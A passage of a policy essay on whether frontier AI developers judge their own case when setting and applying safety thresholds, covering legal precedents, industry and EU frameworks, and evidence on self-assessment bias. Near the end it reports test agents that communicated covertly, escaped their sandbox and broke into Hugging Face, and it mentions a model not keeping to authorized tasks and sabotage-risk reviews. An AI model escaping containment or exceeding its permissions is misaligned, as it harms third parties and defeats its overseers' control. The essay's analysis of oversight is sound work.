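- **Whether the same body applies the rule.** An author who expects someone else to apply a rule has to put what he wants into words that others can read and criticize. If he applies it himself, he can leave the words vague and wait for the case.

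None of these four features is decisive alone. Parliaments routinely pass laws that burden some people more than others, and a club may both write and enforce its membership rules without much objection. All four counted against the telephone company.

The comparison with AI is limited because RTT and UEFA had reason to be too strict with other people's products, while a developer that sets its own threshold has reason to be too lenient with its own. The businesses that RTT and UEFA shut out had the money and legal standing to sue, but leniency endangers the general public, whom competition law mostly does not protect. The European judgments therefore offer a way to reason about AI thresholds but seldom a legal claim against them.

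### Three ways to set an AI threshold

Suppose a threshold requires developers to hold back any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. A group of states, a group of companies or a single company could write that threshold.

| | Treaty for all states | Agreement among leading companies | One company's own policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How general is it? | Covers every state that joins | Covers the signatories, and perhaps later entrants | Covers one company |
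| Does its maker bear the burden? | Yes, unless it writes itself an exemption | Yes, but the signatories can choose a level none expects to reach soon | Only until it amends the policy |
| Do outsiders bear the harm? | Mainly people in states that did not join | The public, which has no vote | The public, which has no vote |
| Does the maker also apply it? | Depends on the treaty | Usually, each company for itself | Yes |

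The treaty has the best claim to count as ordinary legislation. The states writing it have interests, but many of them would be potential victims as well as potential beneficiaries, which is roughly the mixture Madison wanted. They could still draft it to favor themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition is general in form, but it covered exactly the five countries that had already done so, including the two that led the drafting. An AI treaty that exempted models already in use on a certain date could have the same effect. And if only two countries have frontier developers, a threshold for all states may be a bargain between those two about how much risk everyone else should bear.

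The companies' agreement resembles the coal scheme. Competition among the companies would correct some of the bias, because the leading company wants a high threshold that its next model won't reach, while those behind it may prefer a low one that holds the leader back. But they all gain from a threshold that none of them will reach before their next round of sales, so none of them has a reason to argue against it. They could also be too strict about testing, by requiring tests that cost $50 million and that a small rival can't afford. If governments or large customers then dealt only with companies that met the standard, the European judgments would apply almost directly, because the leading companies would control who could enter the market.

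A developer's own policy is the hardest to classify. It controls no competitor, so the legal reasoning about RTT does not apply to it. The law may not have required the company to adopt a threshold, and a voluntary promise is usually better than none, so in that respect the policy looks unobjectionable. The difficulty begins when a model reaches the threshold.

Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that completes at least 20 of 50 difficult hacking tasks, and its new model completes 23. The company could dismiss four of the successes as flukes, which lowers the score to 19, and release the model. That would be adjudication, and the company would plainly be judging its own case. Or it could accept the score, raise the threshold to 30 and release the model. That would be rule-making in form, but the company would still know which model it was deciding about and what the result would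 be, and the public would face the same danger. A rule that forbade only the first course would not protect the public, because the company could take the second.

So an amendment made with a particular model in mind should count as a decision about that model. This also follows from the football judgment's requirement that criteria be published before anyone applies them. The original threshold is different. A company that sets a threshold two years before any model comes near it has an interest in leniency, but does not yet know which products the wording will cover.

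Developers do revise their published thresholds, and can have good reasons to. The company might discover that solutions to ten of the tasks had leaked into the model's training data, so that a score of 23 no longer measured skill. Often nobody notices such a flaw until a model gets a high score, which is also when the company most wants to find one. A ban on all amendments would preserve mistakes and might encourage companies to write thresholds too vague to need amending. The objection is therefore to the company approving the change alone and applying it to the model that prompted it. Most of the objection would disappear if the new threshold applied only to later models, or if someone without a stake had to agree that the old test was faulty.

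### May states bind themselves as they choose?

A government might reply that none of this applies to states. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice said that the rules binding states come from their own free will. The government could argue that a state free to refuse any AI treaty is also free to sign a weak one, and that it isn't judging anyone when it decides how much to promise.

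This is largely correct as an account of how states acquire treaty obligations, and Kant gives a philosophical reason for the same conclusion. In *The Science of Right* he says that it is always possible for a person to wrong someone else when deciding for them, but that he can't wrong himself in what he decides for himself.

Kant's reason also limits the reply, because a state that sets a risk threshold is rarely deciding only about itself. Suppose two states agree to release any model with less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster abroad. Each has consented to the risk from the other's models, but a third state has consented to neither. Under the law of treaties, their agreement can't create obligations for the third state without its consent, so it has no duty to accept their threshold, let alone the harm. If the two governments cite the threshold as proof that the risk is acceptable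 to everyone, they are deciding the third state's case as well as their own.

Even without a treaty, customary law requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously damage other countries. No international court has yet applied this duty to an AI model, and governments would argue about what reasonable care means for software. But states let outsiders set the threshold in an early pollution case. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to a three-member tribunal chaired by a Belgian. The tribunal awarded damages and, in 1941, after years of scientific measurements, set limits on how much sulphur dioxide the smelter could release in different weather and seasons.

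## Do frontier AI developers judge their own case?

No tribunal has set limits on AI models as the Trail arbitrators did on the smelter. Frontier developers still set most of their own limits, though they have promised governments that they will consult outsiders. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine them for neglecting their safety duties under European law. A single release involves at least nine decisions, and whether developers judge their own case varies from one to another.

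### Nine decisions in one release

Suppose a company has trained a model that knows a lot of biology. With invented figures, the decisions might go like this:

1. Choosing the risks. The company decides to study biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not mass manipulation.
2. Setting the threshold. It promises stronger safeguards for any model that gives "significant help" with a biological weapon to someone with an undergraduate science degree.
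3. Designing the test. It plans an experiment in which volunteers with such degrees plan laboratory work, half of them using the model and half using only a search engine.
4. Running the test. It gives the volunteers two days and some training in how to use the model.
5. Judging whether the model has crossed the threshold. The search-engine group gets 40 per cent of the steps right and the other group 55 per cent. The company decides whether 15 points is significant.
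6. Judging the safeguards. It adds a filter that stops 98 out of 100 attempts to get dangerous answers, and decides whether two failures are too many.
7. Releasing the model.
8. Reporting. It decides which of these results to publish.
9. Amending the framework. It decides whether "significant help" was the right threshold after all.

The early decisions can settle the later ones. If the volunteers had had two hours instead of two days, the groups might have finished three points apart, and nobody would have had to think hard about the threshold or the filter.

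### What companies promised at Seoul and Hiroshima

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to assess its models' risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has breached them. If it can't keep a risk below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

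Several clauses mention outsiders. Risk assessments should take account of outside tests "as appropriate", for example by "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Companies should define thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". They should also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess the risks and check that the company follows its framework, so a company that involves no outsiders in this work could meet the commitment by saying so.

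None of these clauses lets an outsider decide anything, and the commitments set no penalty for a company that breaks them. The government they mention most is the company's "home government", meaning that of the country where it has its headquarters. That government is an awkward choice of adviser because it probably has more to gain from the company's success than any other. The commitments give no separate role to the governments of other countries that a model might harm.

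Governments did plan to take over part of the second decision. At the end of the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, issued its own threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It covers models that could significantly help non-experts create biological threats. Like the coal producers' limits on working hours, it is an agreement among companies, but it is much weaker. The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether to investigate further or add safeguards, so a company whose model reaches it does not have to stop.

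The Hiroshima process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7 group of wealthy democracies. The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which calls for "independent external testing measures" alongside a company's own tests. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the code, including whether they use outside experts to assess risks. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers but does not audit them. This reporting framework makes companies easier to compare but leaves them in charge of all nine decisions.

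### The European code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk". A company can show that it meets those duties by following a code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, but Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

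The code takes part of the first decision away from the company by requiring every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company still sets the thresholds, which the code calls tiers. They must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can already do. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and Measure 4.1 assigns that determination to the company.

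Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies. An evaluator counts as independent only if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory". A company can skip outside tests if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody. The company decides whether an exception applies but must justify this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The first draft named the AI Office as a possible tester before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, but the final text does not.

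The code also encourages some separation of roles inside the company. A signatory meets the relevant duty if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. This separation helps, but it is weaker than the independence that kept the Vice-Chancellor's injunction valid in *Dimes*, because that executive draws a salary from the company whose models she assesses and may own its shares.

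A signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report at once and the full one up to 15 business days later. The company does not need the AI Office's approval before selling the model. But the Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that the Commission has appointed a panel of independent scientists to help.

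These powers make the European arrangement resemble *Porter v Magill*, in which a court's power to decide the whole matter afresh made up for the auditor's several roles. But Porter could go to court before she had to pay anything. The Commission may reach its own view only after millions of people have used a model, and an order to withdraw it achieves little if the company has already made it available for anyone to download.

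### What companies' own frameworks provide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and the automation of research. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and their colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and another employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any plans to release or develop models.

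The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and oversees how staff carry it out. Coke's complaint that the College's censors were judges, ministers and parties at once would fit this post quite well.

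Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the published version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes this as a very high bar. Anthropic's own officers decide whether a model meets it.

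Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, the Trust must approve them, and they can publish their criticisms. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, normally after the chief executive has approved it, and they can't block a release. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

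Anthropic sometimes invites more scrutiny than this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questioned the method of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic has also used a less independent reviewer, its own AI model Claude. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might act against people's interests.

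OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) works similarly. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Outsiders test a model when OpenAI thinks this is warranted and feasible. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

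A Chinese example comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a framework under which developers sort their own models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer should add safeguards in the yellow zone and suspend work in the red one.

The table shows who makes each decision under these arrangements.

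| Decision | Seoul | Hiroshima | EU code | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Risks | Company | Company, with examples from the G7 | Code fixes four; company adds others | Company | Company |
| 2. Threshold | Company, with advice from "trusted actors" | Company | Company | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Scaling Officer | Leadership, on internal advice |
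| 3. Test design | Company | Company | Company and outside evaluators, with exceptions | Company | Company |
| 4. Running the test | Company; outsiders "as appropriate" | Company; it reports any outside help | Company and outside evaluators, with exceptions | Company; outsiders "as appropriate" | Company; outsiders if it sees a need |
| 5. Threshold crossed? | Company | Company | Company | Chief executive and Scaling Officer | Leadership, on internal advice |
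| 6. Safeguards adequate? | Company | Company | Company | Chief executive and Scaling Officer; sometimes board and Trust | Leadership, on internal advice |
| 7. Release | Company | Company | Company; Commission can restrict or withdraw | Same as for safeguards | Leadership; board committee can reverse |
| 8. Reporting | Company; may tell its home government more | Company; OECD publishes | Company, to the AI Office and partly to the public | Company; outside review in some cases | Company |
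| 9. Amendment | Company, with public reasons | Company | Company, with a record of changes for the AI Office | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Scaling Officer | Leadership, on internal advice |

Outsiders have the most influence over testing, but even there the company often sets the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. No outsider makes the fifth or sixth decision under any of the five arrangements, although the Commission can now disagree afterwards.

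State law adds some force to the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but each company still writes its own framework. Anthropic uses separate documents to comply with such laws, so it still describes its better-known policy as voluntary. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi lists, considers the compliance document weaker than the policy.

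### Changing the rules

Anthropic has often amended its policy, and its published log shows in unusual detail how a company judges and rewrites its own rules. Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 the company reviewed the policy's first year and found four shortfalls. For example, it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic concluded that none of the four had made its models appreciably less safe. It then extended the three-month interval to six months and changed or clarified the policy on two of the other points.

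Anthropic found the breach, decided it was minor and relaxed the rule it had broken, without needing anyone else's agreement. It did not have to publish any of this, and there may well be good reason to change a rule that leads to hurried tests.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise. It had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It now commits to delay in two situations, and Anthropic itself decides whether either applies. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second,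 it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it has not yet matched them.

Some people had taken the old promise as firm. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct, but a promise gives the public little protection if the company that made it can withdraw it.

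Smaller amendments can matter as much, because they affect findings about particular models. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report as a precaution. It reworded the threshold in April and again in July.

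Under the July wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is a plausible reason. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools only restore the old pace, then AI is doubling the speed of research, but this doubling does not count. Anthropic reasons that progress in that case would probably continue at the same pace rather than accelerate.

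That is a respectable argument, and the log does not show that Anthropic reworded the threshold to let a particular model pass. But the threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, so when Anthropic rewords it, Anthropic also changes when it must obtain an outside review and when its promises to delay apply.

### Decisions that went against the company

Developers sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions about their own models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated the cyber risk of its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest level in its framework. The 2025 version of the framework reserves this level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems without human help. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests,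 that model had not reliably kept to the tasks its operators authorized.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September 2026, concludes that the model has reached the first of the policy's two weapons thresholds, which requires stronger safeguards, but not the second. Anthropic had revised the second threshold in May. In 2025, the equivalent threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. A model now has to be able to stand in for one of a few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. It is hard to say which test is stricter, because the new one demands more of the model but also covers groups smaller than a state.

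In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Mathur also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei also called for laws that would let regulators block the release and even the internal use of models, and for evaluators with access like an employee's.

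These decisions count against the idea that self-assessment is a sham. The objection that the company has an interest remains, because Lord Cottenham's good character was no defence in *Dimes*. The decisions are more relevant to apparent bias, since a fair-minded observer might trust a company that has held back a product to its own disadvantage. That observer would also notice that a Critical rating advertises a model's power, and that OpenAI began releasing Astra within days, after deciding for itself that its safeguards were good enough. If OpenAI's staff had decided that GPT-6.1's behaviour was tolerable, the public might never have learned that they had faced a decision.

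### Claims and certificates

AI companies usually issue no certificate for their models, although people often say that they certify their own. A certificate is a formal statement that a product meets a standard, and other people can rely on it. The Belgian telephone company issued something similar when it approved a rival's telephone. Even when European law lets manufacturers vouch for their own toys or machines, they sign a declaration that the product meets legal requirements and take legal responsibility for it.

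A system card or Risk Report is a published claim that the company has assessed a model and found the risk acceptable, generally by its own standard. Reports that companies send to the AI Office are closer to a legal declaration, because the Commission can punish a company that fails in its duties. But the AI Office does not issue a certificate, and a company that says its model "complies with the EU code" is still giving its own opinion.

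### Which decisions the rule covers

Read strictly, the rule covers only decisions that apply a standard to a particular case. A company makes such a decision when it judges whether a model has crossed the threshold or whether the model's safeguards are adequate. Releasing the model is also such a decision if it depends on the company's finding that the risk is acceptable. Amending the standard counts too if the company does it with a particular model in mind.

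A developer that decides whether to release a model is deciding for other people as well as itself, like a state that sets a risk threshold. That is a reason to call the decision judging, though a developer might object that nobody uses the word when other manufacturers decide whether to sell their products.

A developer has a better defence in Gross's distinction between interpreting an obligation and deciding a dispute. The European Commission can now overrule a developer's finding, so in Europe the finding is closer to an interpretation than a decision. But under the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima framework and the companies' own policies, the developer's finding is final in practice.

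On a loose reading, the rule covers any decision that lets an interested party steer the result, including choosing the risks, setting the threshold, designing the test and running it. For example, a company that chooses a two-hour test may get the result it wants even if it judges the findings fairly.

Reporting is the weakest example on the list of a developer judging its own case. Parties to a lawsuit give their own accounts, and this is acceptable so long as the other side can see the evidence and reply. A developer's report falls under the loose reading of the rule only because the company also chooses what to leave out, and the people at risk usually can't find out what it omitted.

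## Does judging one's own case produce biased results?

As *Dimes* showed, the rule against judging one's own case does not depend on proof that an interest affected the decision. But Hobbes's first reason for the rule was that people favour themselves, and researchers can test that claim. The votes of national judges at the International Court of Justice offer some support for it. Other evidence comes from experiments, the inquiries into two air crashes and, more recently, AI companies.

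A company that assesses its own product can mislead the public in at least four ways. It can report a false result, such as a measurement nobody took. It can test selectively, by running or publishing only the tests it expects to do well on. It can interpret an accurate result leniently. It can find or disclose a problem late. An outsider who repeats a published test should catch a false result, but will usually miss selective testing, leniency and delay.

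### People who knew which side they were on

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments they ran with colleagues. They gave pairs of students the papers from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they bargained, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same papers. A close guess earned a bonus, so the students had no reason to exaggerate. Each pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both sides money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

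In one experiment, some students learned which side they were on before they read the papers, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who knew beforehand, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among those who found out afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Everyone had read the same papers, so learning their side first must have changed how the students weighed them.

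Warning students about this bias did not help much, because they expected it in their opponents rather than themselves. But in one experiment, asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides based their arguments on salaries in comparable districts, but the unions tended to pick better-paying districts than the boards did. This is a form of selective testing, since each side could quote accurate salaries and still reach the conclusion it wanted.

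These experiments show that people can be biased while trying to be accurate, but the results may not fully apply to a company's safety staff. The students had to argue for one side, whereas safety staff are supposed to look for problems, and some take the job because they worry about the technology. Still, professional training does not fully protect against bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness in practising lawyers as well as students.

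### The auditors of Gujarat

An outside auditor can also have an interest in the result if the company he inspects chooses and pays him. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits by auditors they choose and pay themselves. An auditor may not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who cheat. Even so, auditors and factory managers told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

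Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of these for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
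- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system. There, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Misreporting was especially common for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7 per cent of plants over the particulate limit when the true figure was 59 per cent.

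Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is the best evidence available that a stake in the outcome changes what an assessor reports. But Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central fund, the checks and the bonuses together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. An AI developer that lets outsiders choose its auditor but keeps paying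 the bill might not get the same result.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what self-assessment can miss even when a regulator is supposed to oversee it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives" while they acted for the government. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it.

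The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, blames faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and an FAA that had come to serve the company it regulated. When it announced the findings, the committee (2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the software in a simulator, and had called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA, its customers or the pilots who would fly the plane. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found no legal duty to do so.

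The committee also found that authorized representatives had several times failed to alert the FAA to possible problems. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the FAA did not hear of them and Boeing did not change the design enough. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied had perceived possible undue pressure. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

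Most of this was selective reporting and lenient interpretation. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules, which the committee took as a sign that the rules were inadequate. Good Morning America reported that the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told Congress the system was not broken. An expert panel appointed by the US transportation secretary also concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound but needed improvement.

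An inquiry into two crashes can't establish how often delegation goes wrong, because it doesn't examine the planes that fly safely. It does weaken a common defence of self-assessment, that a company has a strong incentive to avoid a disaster that would ruin its reputation. Boeing had that incentive too, and the crashes cost it more than $20 billion.

### Do AI companies inflate their test scores?

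Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, checked the simplest suspicion about AI developers, which is that they make up or exaggerate their results. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and compared its own score with the developer's published one for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI had reported 85.7 per cent for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch measured 84.5 per cent. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

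A third party reported one of the eight published scores, and developers reported the other seven themselves. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, but on average the seven were only about a point higher. That difference could be due to chance, and it would matter little even if it weren't. On this evidence, developers do not routinely publish false scores.

The finding covers one model per company and one test, which outsiders can repeat cheaply, so a company that lied would probably be caught. Llama 4 shows how a company can look better without reporting anything false. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Meta then advertised the high ranking of a version different from the one it released to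 the public.

Trying many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but luck varies each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level. A company that publishes only that score gives a false impression, even though the result is real.

In tests for dangerous abilities, a company may instead want a low score, and a model can score low because it was given poor tools or too little time. Outsiders can rarely repeat these tests the way Epoch repeated GPQA, because the questions may be secret and the safeguards that protect the public can also interfere with testing.

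### Promises that companies interpret for themselves

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over 50 per cent. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have had security measures it didn't disclose, sometimes for good reasons. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't check these promises than that companies have broken them.

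Google let the public use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later. The company called the release experimental and took this to mean that the report was not yet due. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google's reading was possible, since the commitments do not define a release precisely, but Google resolved the ambiguity itself and benefited from the result.

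### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

The non-profit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave METR confidential material, so the reviews allow a rare comparison between a company's judgment and an outsider's on much the same evidence.

In 2025 Anthropic concluded that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low. But it thought Opus 4 might in theory be reasoning towards harmful ends "instinctively", in a way that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, and this slightly reduced its confidence.

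Anthropic and METR differed more over Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but that its reasoning was weak in several places. The two disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's tests were to detect a model with harmful aims. METR (2026) reviewed a February version of the report and a March revision, and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines of the revision.

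Another review dealt with the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or its less capable models causing a catastrophe this way was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and that this could also be dangerous. The review also cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had relied on.

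These disagreements are about how much the evidence proves, and METR did not treat Anthropic's results as false. A company with a stake in the outcome may well find its own argument more convincing than an outsider does, as the students in the bargaining experiments did. But two careful groups can also disagree about hard questions without either being biased, and three reviews of a company that volunteered for them are too few to show whether bias caused these disagreements. METR acknowledged in the 2025 review that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust and that the process would not work against a developer who tried to game it.

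In September 2025 OpenAI said that the UK government's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to fixes. OpenAI may have missed the flaws because of bias, or because more testers find more flaws.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and switched off some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to communicate, escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

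Three sources together give a fairly exact timeline of the Hugging Face incident: OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026); Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026); and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents going online without permission. |
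| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents using a message board. The staff on call let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation. It closes some gaps and restarts the tests within days. |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe. |
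| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR publishes an investigation it carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned the truth in part when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

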